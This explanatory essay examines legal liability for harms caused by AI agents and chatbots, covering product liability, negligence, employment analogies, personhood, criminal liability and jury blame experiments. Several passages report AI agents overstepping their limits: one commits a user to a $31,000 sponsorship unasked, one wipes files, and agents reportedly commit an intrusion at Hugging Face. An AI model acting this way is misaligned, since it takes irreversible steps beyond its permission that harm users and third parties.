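Claimants already use the first two rules against AI companies. The third needs some adjustment, because software isn't legally an employee, and the fourth is only a proposal. The architects' contract with the records company might also determine the outcome, for example by capping what the company owes them, but they have no contract with the developer.

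### A defective product

Product liability fits the view that the deletion was a malfunction, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knew or wanted. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as a cracked sensor, and the maker is liable for it even if the maker was careful. A design defect affects every copy of the product. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

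Most harmful AI outputs come from training rather than a faulty part, so courts usually treat them as design defects, according to *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025). Two main tests apply to design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents make this argument about ChatGPT (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The architects could argue that anyone would expect an agent to check before it destroys the only copy of something. Under the risk-utility test, they would have to show that the developer could reasonably have made the agent safer, perhaps by requiring a human to confirm every permanent deletion.

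The risk-utility test is less strict than "product liability" sounds. The developer pays only if it should have designed the agent differently, which is close to requiring that it was careless. If the deletion was an accident that no reasonable design would have prevented, the architects receive no compensation.

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable for it without proof of carelessness. This rule may be hard to apply. An engineer can tell that a sensor is cracked by comparing it with the maker's specification, but training data has no such specification. A court would have to decide what data would have been adequate, probably by considering what a reasonable developer would have used.

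Scholars also disagree about the value of a warning. Herbosch thinks users who understand a system's risks and use it anyway should bear more of the responsibility. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reply in effect that a warning doesn't excuse careless design. In this case the developer would have warned the records company, not the architects, so a good warning would be a reason to make the records company pay, but not to leave the architects with the loss.

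American courts also tend not to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases. The architects might therefore have to persuade a judge that deleted drawings count as damaged property.

#### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), products now include AI systems and other software, whether supplied inside a device, on their own or as an online service. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and it applies to products that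 reach the market after that date.

The architects would still get nothing under the directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, only natural persons can claim, which rules out a firm. The directive also covers destroyed data only if it was not for professional use, so an architect who worked alone could not claim either. If the same agent had wiped a retired couple's home videos, the couple could claim from the developer.

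A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could matter a great deal for chatbots.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son. The company argued that its app, Character.AI, was a service, so product liability didn't apply. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the product claims.

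American courts don't generally treat words or ideas as products, and neither did Conway. She ruled that Character.AI was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters said to her son. She had also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway treated these last three as design choices, and reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of them.

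Product law therefore applies least easily to what looks most like an act, the chatbot's own words to a boy. Conway separately let a negligence claim about the company's conduct go ahead, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it.

The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. Mealey's, in *Judge* (2025), summarised it as deciding that the chatbot's output isn't protected speech and that Google's involvement makes Google liable. But Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", when a judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, criticises the effect of this assumption on Google. Conway found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective, because employees had allegedly raised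 concerns about the technology before Google decided not to launch it in 2021. But she couldn't consider evidence of what Google later did to correct the problems.

No jury will hear that evidence, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC 17 News reports that these included Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the settlement terms were not immediately available.

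Later rulings have mostly been about procedure. In February 2026, a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. According to the National Law Review, the claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing. In April, a federal judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI had wanted the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

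State governments have relied on a different kind of claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawsuits eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 echo earlier ones against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent judgments that OpenAI did wrong.

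### Proving that a company was careless

If the architects blame the companies, they can sue for negligence. Under one test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose backups of the drawings would have cost the records company $600 a year, and without them there was a 1% chance each year of losing the files. The expected loss was 1% of $100,000, or $1,000 a year, so the company should have paid for backups. If the chance was only 0.1%, the expected loss was $100 a year, so the company was entitled to take the risk and the architects bear the whole loss. With a new AI agent, nobody may know which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

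The architects also have to prove that the carelessness caused their loss. If the developer skipped tests that had a 40% chance of catching the problem, they would normally lose, because claimants must show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice that lets patients recover for the lost chance of a better result. The developer would then owe 40% of the loss, or $40,000.

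These things are hard for outsiders to prove, as Herbosch acknowledges, because the companies have most of the evidence and expertise. A claimant can see that the drawings are gone but not how the developer tested the agent. So a claimant who judges the deletion as company conduct may be right about who is at fault and still lose the case.

#### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

In May 2026, Colorado passed a law on how to divide liability for one type of harm when a developer and a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) are both at fault. The law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

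If such a system leads to unlawful discrimination, the developer and the deployer are liable according to their relative fault (DLA Piper, 2026). Suppose a rejected tenant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer 70% at fault for a biased scoring system and the landlord 30% at fault for ignoring complaints about it. The developer's share is $70,000 and the landlord's is $30,000. Neither can avoid its share by contract, because the law voids clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own violations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Without this rule, a large developer could make every small customer sign such a clause.

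The rule would not help the architects, who have suffered no discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) states that the rule creates no new right to sue. It only divides fault in suits that people could already bring. But it is a clear example of a rule that treats AI harm as company conduct, and it assigns none of the fault to the system's own "decision".

### The AI as an employee

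An employer has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a human clerk had deleted the drawings without checking for another copy, the architects could collect the $100,000 from the records company by proving that the clerk was careless. They would not have to prove anything about the company's managers.

It is less clear what it would mean for an AI agent to be careless or to intend something. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts avoid the question by treating an AI program as having intended any result that was reasonably foreseeable, and otherwise comparing what it does with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. The people and companies that use the programs would be liable. In the architects' case, it would be enough that a reasonable employee who had to free up space would have checked first.

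Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law considers a defendant's state of mind to protect people's liberty, and an AI program has no liberty to protect. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Without this rule, people might avoid saying true things for fear of a mistaken lawsuit. An AI program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

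The weak point in this argument is that the company behind the program has reason to fear liability. It might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, which would keep accurate information from readers along with the errors. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts don't protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. This doesn't fully address the worry that a cautious company would also suppress true statements.

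#### Who the employer is

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also borrows from employment law but often holds a different party liable. In one case he discusses, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. Yao argues that the man set only the goal and the agent chose the means, so the man was more like someone who hires an independent contractor. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' methods. Yao would place liability on whoever let the agent make such commitments without asking for confirmation.

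Yao would have courts read the agent's log to see whether the harmful step served the user's goal. Deleting files frees up space, so the records company would be in much the same position as the man in Davos, unless the company had given the agent unlimited permission to delete. If the log showed that the agent had abandoned the task to pursue its own aim, Yao would compare it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a substantial departure from the job. An employer isn't liable for a frolic, and the developer would then be strictly liable for having built an agent that could abandon its task.

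This result is fair to the man in Davos but not to the architects. They could have collected from the records company if it had used a clerk, but now they would have to pursue a developer they have never dealt with. Ayres and Balkin hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. Their rule seems better here, since the records company chose to use the AI and can still try to recover the money from the developer.

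#### The vendor as an agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company, Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected every time. He sued the company, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Federal law on job discrimination covers employers and their agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was an agent because employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

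Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about discriminatory effects, which don't require a motive. The dismissal is consistent with Bigman and colleagues' finding that participants were less willing to hold a company liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm had done the screening. Workday could still have to pay under the remaining claims, even though people are less angry about that kind of discrimination.

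### Whether a company can blame its AI in court

In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the discount after they had travelled. Air Canada refused to pay, and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

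The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot as part of its website, like any other page, so it didn't need to treat the chatbot as an employee. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but it's hard to see how Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity could have succeeded anywhere. Under that argument, Moffatt would have had to sue a program that had no money.

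California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI has warned of agents that take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but the lack of human direction would not excuse the company in a California court.

AB 316 removes one defence, but the architects would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the companies could still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the deletion or that somebody else was to blame. OpenAI already uses both arguments in cases about ChatGPT. It is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at a university, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's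 Crimes*. In the Raines' case, it pointed to Adam's breach of its terms of use. The family's lawyer complained that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else", ThePrint reports.

Developers may now rely mainly on arguing that they couldn't foresee the harm, in place of the argument that AB 316 bars. A developer can nearly always say that it didn't foresee the exact steps by which an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability just because those steps were novel, complex or obscure. On that view, the developer only needs to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, such as that an agent with permission to delete files would sooner or later delete the wrong ones.

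### The AI as a person

If the agent were a legal person, the architects could sue it directly. They would have to prove that it was at fault, and even then it would own nothing to pay them with. A law could require such agents to carry insurance, but a minimum cover of $50,000 would pay for only half of the architects' loss. The developer and the records company might argue that they were not liable for the agent's debts, just as shareholders can argue that they are not liable for a company's. Legal personhood, which treats AI most fully as an agent, could therefore be the best outcome for the firms behind it.

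In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents act with no identifiable human in that position.

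A court can also take an AI's apparent intentions into account without making it a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They separate the question of whether something is a legal person from the question of whose intent and responsibility its conduct shows. Jones Walker quotes them as saying that the second "can operate without status". A judge could then find that the agent had deleted the drawings deliberately and hold a company liable for it.

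#### Making companies criminally liable

That idea is most controversial in criminal law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and argues that developers should design agents to obey the law. OpenAI's agents did such things at Hugging Face, but there was no obvious defendant. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains why. An American corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work for its benefit, and an English corporation can be guilty of a crime that a senior manager commits, but both rules require a human with a guilty mind.

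*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written after the intrusion, proposes that anyone who deploys an AI be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. If a crime requires intent, the court would look for that intent in the AI. If the log showed that the records company's agent had worked out that the drawings belonged to a client and deleted them anyway, the company could be guilty of deliberately destroying its client's data, even if nobody at the company knew.

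One reader objected that if your dog bites someone, it is reasonable to make you pay the medical bills, and perhaps more if the dog has bitten people before, but "frankly deranged" to treat you as if you had bitten the victim yourself. The post's author replied that an AI is far more like an employee than a dog. Another example in the discussion supports this by contrasting AI with a tractor, which does not break into a neighbour's shed to steal seeds when it is used to plant them.

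The reply is reasonable as a description of AI agents, but it doesn't justify the proposal. As the critic pointed out, prosecutors would rarely charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee either. The comparison with employees is a good reason to make the company pay damages, but not a good reason to convict it. Another reader did find a real gap. A human employee who hacked a competitor could go to prison and would probably lose the job, whereas an AI model can stay in use. Some readers therefore wanted courts to temporarily ban the model and closely related ones. Others objected that this would punish every business that had built on the model for what one customer had made it do.

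Slabe prefers a new offence of failing to prevent harm, adapted from a British law on corporate fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to show that the AI intended anything, because the company would be answering for its own failure. This offence fits lay judgments of company conduct better than the rival proposal does, and it gives companies a reason to keep good records of their safety work. One reader of the post noted that under an ordinary negligence rule, a company may prefer not to look for risks, because what it finds could be used against it.

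The architects might gain little from this, because a loss of $100,000 could fall below the threshold and a fine would go to the state. Slabe sees compensation as the job of civil law. He is sympathetic to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability in tort, under which developers of the most advanced AI would pay for the damage it caused even if they had been careful, as keepers of wild animals do.

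### Why guilty minds are a problem for punitive damages too

Punitive damages raise the same difficulty in civil cases, because they are meant to punish. In California, a claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. A company owes them for an employee's malicious act only if one of its directors, officers or managing agents took part in the act, approved it, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee with conscious disregard for others' safety or rights.

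So even if a court treated the agent as an employee and found that it had deleted the drawings on purpose, the records company would normally owe only the $100,000. To win punitive damages, the architects would need evidence about people, such as an email showing that a director knew the agent had already wiped two other clients' files and left it running. Likewise, the jury that ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages over the Key Largo crash was judging the company, not its software.

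A court could instead infer a state of mind from what the AI did. For criminal cases, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested counting an AI's conduct as the company's if the company controls the AI and benefits from it, and inferring a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult to prove, and the architects have only one deletion to point to. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that AI programs intend foreseeable consequences would work for a single event but would be a weak basis for punishment. Almost every careless error has foreseeable consequences, so courts using the presumption could treat ordinary negligence as deliberate wrongdoing.

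### Whether the law follows lay judgment or corrects it

Some liability rules depend on public opinion. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it falls short of what ordinary customers expect. If people compare AI with perfection, as Hidalgo suggests, almost any harmful error could make an AI product defective. The European directive refers instead to what people are entitled to expect. This gives judges more discretion, because people may not be entitled to everything they expect.

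Other rules conflict with public opinion. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI more than the user who had only asked it for money, but no American court can find an AI at fault. AB 316 probably departs more from people's judgments of users than from their judgments of developers. People didn't excuse the makers of the factory robot George when it chose to kill, but they blamed the user in the hacking story much less when the AI chose the hack. In California, a real user in his position could not use the AI's autonomy as a defense, though he could still argue that he had not foreseen what it would do.

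There is a good case for correcting people's tendency to blame the AI. Herbosch argues that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, usually the developer, largely regardless of how guilty anyone seems. A developer can add a confirmation step once for all its customers, and a records company can buy backups for $600. Blaming the agent neither restores the drawings nor pays for new ones. Danaher, on the other hand, worries that people will lose trust in courts that punish nobody for a serious harm. That is a better reason to punish careless managers than to blame software.

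In the United States, however, jurors often apply these rules, and they bring their own judgments. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns companies that jurors tend to see an AI system as a familiar product that lacks proper safeguards once the claimant's lawyer has told them, "They didn't have to design it this way." That would help the architects against the developer, but a juror convinced that the agent itself was to blame cannot record that on the verdict form.

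## What jurors do with blame aimed at a machine

A juror who can't record blame for an AI system has to give that blame to somebody else or drop it. Nguyen and colleagues let 199 Americans blame an AI, then took that option away to measure how much of the blame shifted to the victim or the AI's user.

The participants came from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research volunteers. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits over an unintended $100,000 loss. In each lawsuit, the victim was suing both the user and the deployer, which here means the company that had built the AI and put it into use.

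| Case | What happened | Participants who gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers. The author lost a book deal | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business files from their shared server | 37% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, some made without AI. A scammer used one to get a ransom from her husband | 16% |
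| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored a warning in an AI's diet plan and fasted on the advice of the friend who gave it to him | 10% |

Participants first learned a simplified test for negligence, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They were then told that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, they learned how the law bases payments on fault and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant could owe.

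In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case, mostly in the manuscript and data cases, which the researchers had written so that the deployer contributed to the harm. One participant, who seems to have judged the deletion as the AI's act, gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35% but was already thinking about the company, adding that the AI could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

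People who saw more of a mind in AI hardly blamed it more. Fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and either correlation could be due to chance. The questions about mind concerned the AI systems participants use in daily life, not the ones in the lawsuits, which weakens this as evidence against the idea that perceiving a mind in AI increases blame. Two-thirds of participants also rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, which left little variation that could correlate with fault.

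The Path Model did better. Participants answered its questions about cause, obligation and capacity for each person or company. In the second phase, when their answers ranked one party above another, they gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random. But two parties with identical answers got similar shares only 37% of the time. The model is therefore fairly good at predicting which party gets more fault, but not how much each gets.

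### Two ways to measure the leak

Three participants each initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The table shows how they then differed in handling the AI's 15%. It also shows what the author would receive under a common pair of rules, in which victims lose their own share of the $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share.

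| What the participant did | Author | Deployer | Editor | Author receives | If the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Rescaled the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The second participant divided the remaining shares by 0.85 so that they added up to 100% again. Nguyen and colleagues' absolute measure uses the first row as its standard, which gives 8 points of leakage in the second row and 25 in the third. Their proportional measure uses the second row as its standard, which gives no leakage there and about 17 points in the third.

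Of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) leaked by the absolute measure. Blame went to the user in 48 of them and to the victim in 40, including 17 in which it went to both. By the proportional measure, 26 of 95 judgments (27%) leaked, leaving out two that had given the AI all the fault, since there was nothing to rescale.

Which measure is fairer depends on what the AI resembles. If it is like an employee, its share belongs to the deployer, as under vicarious liability. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. If the AI is like a bankrupt defendant, American courts usually rescale the remaining shares to total 100%. A California court turned shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80% when another defendant couldn't pay. The 73% therefore includes many judgments that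 merely follow ordinary legal practice. The 27% is better evidence that jurors shift blame towards victims and users, and it amounts to about 7% of all the judgments in the study.

Even some of that shift may be reasonable. About a quarter of the judgments that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, in which the deployer had not contributed to the harm. A juror who gave the AI's share to the deployer in those cases would have made a company pay for something it didn't cause. Participants might also have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. They saw their earlier answers, so they weren't misremembering them, but no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the form.

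The user's share of the blame may depend on who else can be blamed. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their hacking story, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the losses. When Nguyen and colleagues instead removed a party, the user's share often rose. A larger share for the user would be bad for victims, because a user usually has less money than a company.

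### How a few points of fault become a large loss

Some American states have thresholds that make small shifts in blame expensive. Under one such rule, a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed. The first participant assigned the deployer 55%, so the author could collect the full $90,000 from it. The second assigned it 47%, so it would owe only $47,000. If the editor had no money, that 8-point difference would cost the author $43,000. Under the strictest rule, contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so the author would lose the whole award in all three cases.

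Few jurors adjusted their percentages after learning about such rules. In 10 of 258 judgments, the percentage crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned only rules without thresholds. Pooled results for all four rules tested showed a shift of about 4 percentage points towards outcomes that helped the victim, which was only just statistically significant.

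The participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention the rule when they explained their decisions. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and called this "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not stated in the case.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the whole award from either, without tempting many jurors to invent fault. That would protect the author if the editor had no money. It would not help when the blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments, because the victim's share comes off the award first.

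### Doctors who follow or ignore AI advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or a much higher one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

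Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and with German doctors and laypeople. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
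|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 sample, an AI recommendation that matched the doctor's choice raised the doctor's score by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would increase doctors' risk of liability, but these jurors did not judge doctors who rejected such advice more favorably than those who followed it.

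Tacconelli and colleagues report that their American results replicate the earlier ones. The pattern is the same, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI between 2020 and 2023, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

People can judge a radiologist more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice when the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. That share fell to half if an AI had also missed the bleeding, and rose to nearly three-quarters if the AI had found it.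 Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls the increase an "AI penalty" and suggests that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it called a scan clear. This information reduced support for the patient from half to a third in the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein's explanation is that people who know an AI makes mistakes sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it. That doesn't quite fit this version, because the radiologist had agreed with the AI. If the error rate sounded low, participants may have reasoned that a scan misread by such a reliable system must have been hard to read.

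The radiologist's working method also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 people in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The mistake and the injury were the same, so participants must have been judging how carefully the radiologist had worked. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will protect themselves by no longer disagreeing with AI, and that patients will bear the cost of unnecessary tests.

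Participants in these studies judged a doctor who followed an AI's bad advice less harshly than one who made the same choice against its advice, which doesn't fit the idea that blame simply passes from an AI to whoever used it. They seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as evidence of what a careful doctor would do, much like a second opinion. But they could judge only the doctor, so the studies can't show whether the blame that doctors avoided went to the AI, its maker, the hospital or no one.

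### Wanting to punish a machine

Dividing fault determines who pays, but people may also want the machine punished. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about an offence committed by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for humans).

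Before reading about the offence, participants who would judge a machine rated whether punishing one would achieve anything. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that punishment would work as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own the assets needed to pay a fine (−0.96).

Averaging different people together could explain some of this conflict, since those who expected punishment to deter machines wanted more of it (a correlation of 0.34). But Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machines despite their doubts. The researchers suggest that people may want the machine reformed, because participants thought it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). Their data count against this explanation, because people who believed more strongly in reform did not want more punishment (a correlation of −0.02).

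It seems more likely that people want to express anger or condemnation, whether or not it affects the machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less, and later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. A questionnaire about the purposes of punishment would probably miss this impulse.

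Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the courts' response to a serious AI harm leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. Unlike Danaher's retribution gap, it concerns how victims feel afterwards. Courts could punish a developer in the AI's place, but the legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Courts could also order the AI's deletion, but people may not regard that as punishment.

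Ungless and colleagues reviewed existing research and collected no data, so the satisfaction gap is still a hypothesis. Some evidence suggests the gap may not be large. Lima and colleagues' participants also wanted to punish the people and companies connected with the machine, and a juror in Nguyen and colleagues' study wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether people still want to punish a machine once its manufacturer has paid.

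### How far online participants resemble a jury

Nguyen and colleagues' participants were probably better educated and more careful than most juries. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed tests of arithmetic and reading comprehension, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. In their medical study, Tobia and colleagues dropped a third of those who finished the survey for failing comprehension checks, whereas a court still counts the votes of jurors who misunderstood the evidence. The study's results were much the same with everyone included.

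The written cases also presented as settled some facts that lawyers would dispute. In the data-loss case, the researchers told participants that the deployer could easily have made the AI ask for consent before deleting files. In a real trial, the company's expert might say that constant requests for consent would make the product useless. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they left out opposing experts, and that jurors might tend to believe the expert who favours AI.

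Real jurors would never see the AI on a list of parties who could be at fault. They would start with the three-party form, which leaves out the AI. The longer list may have prompted participants to blame the AI, and anyone who gave it 15% then had to reassign that 15%. To find out whether victims lose money because people blame AI, researchers would need a group that saw only the three-party form.

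Participants also decided alone, whereas jurors have to agree on a verdict or at least argue about it. About a quarter of the judgments in the study gave the AI some fault. If jurors were like these participants, 97% of twelve-person juries would include at least one juror who blamed the AI, but only about 1% would have a majority who did. The effect on verdicts would then depend largely on whether those few persuaded the others, which the study did not test.

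Nguyen and colleagues cite research on real juries, with mixed results. Valerie Hans found that jurors were suspicious of injured people who sued, which would shift blame to the victim, but also that they expected better conduct from corporations than from individuals. Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with no award. This may mean that real jurors pay more attention to the money than the participants with the calculator did, though the states may also differ in other ways.

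## How much safer than people a machine must be before people accept it

Jurors judge a harm after it happens, but people must also decide beforehand how much risk to accept from a machine. Someone who blames software more than a human for the same crash might also want the software to crash less often. If they want this because they see the machine as an agent, people who see it as a mere product should accept it once it is as safe as an ordinary person.

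A machine's safety factor is the human rate of harm divided by the machine's rate. If human drivers killed ten people per billion miles and driverless cars killed two, the cars would have a safety factor of 5.

### What a demand for extra safety implies

A simple formula can illustrate the demand, though it isn't a finding about how people think. Suppose people count one death caused by a machine as w deaths caused by humans, and the machine's death rate is r times the human rate. They accept the machine when

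w × r ≤ 1

The machine's safety factor is 1/r, so people accept the machine only if 1/r is at least w. The table applies this to a country where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and machines would take over all the driving.

| w (also the required safety factor) | Most deaths a year people would accept from machines | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | None |
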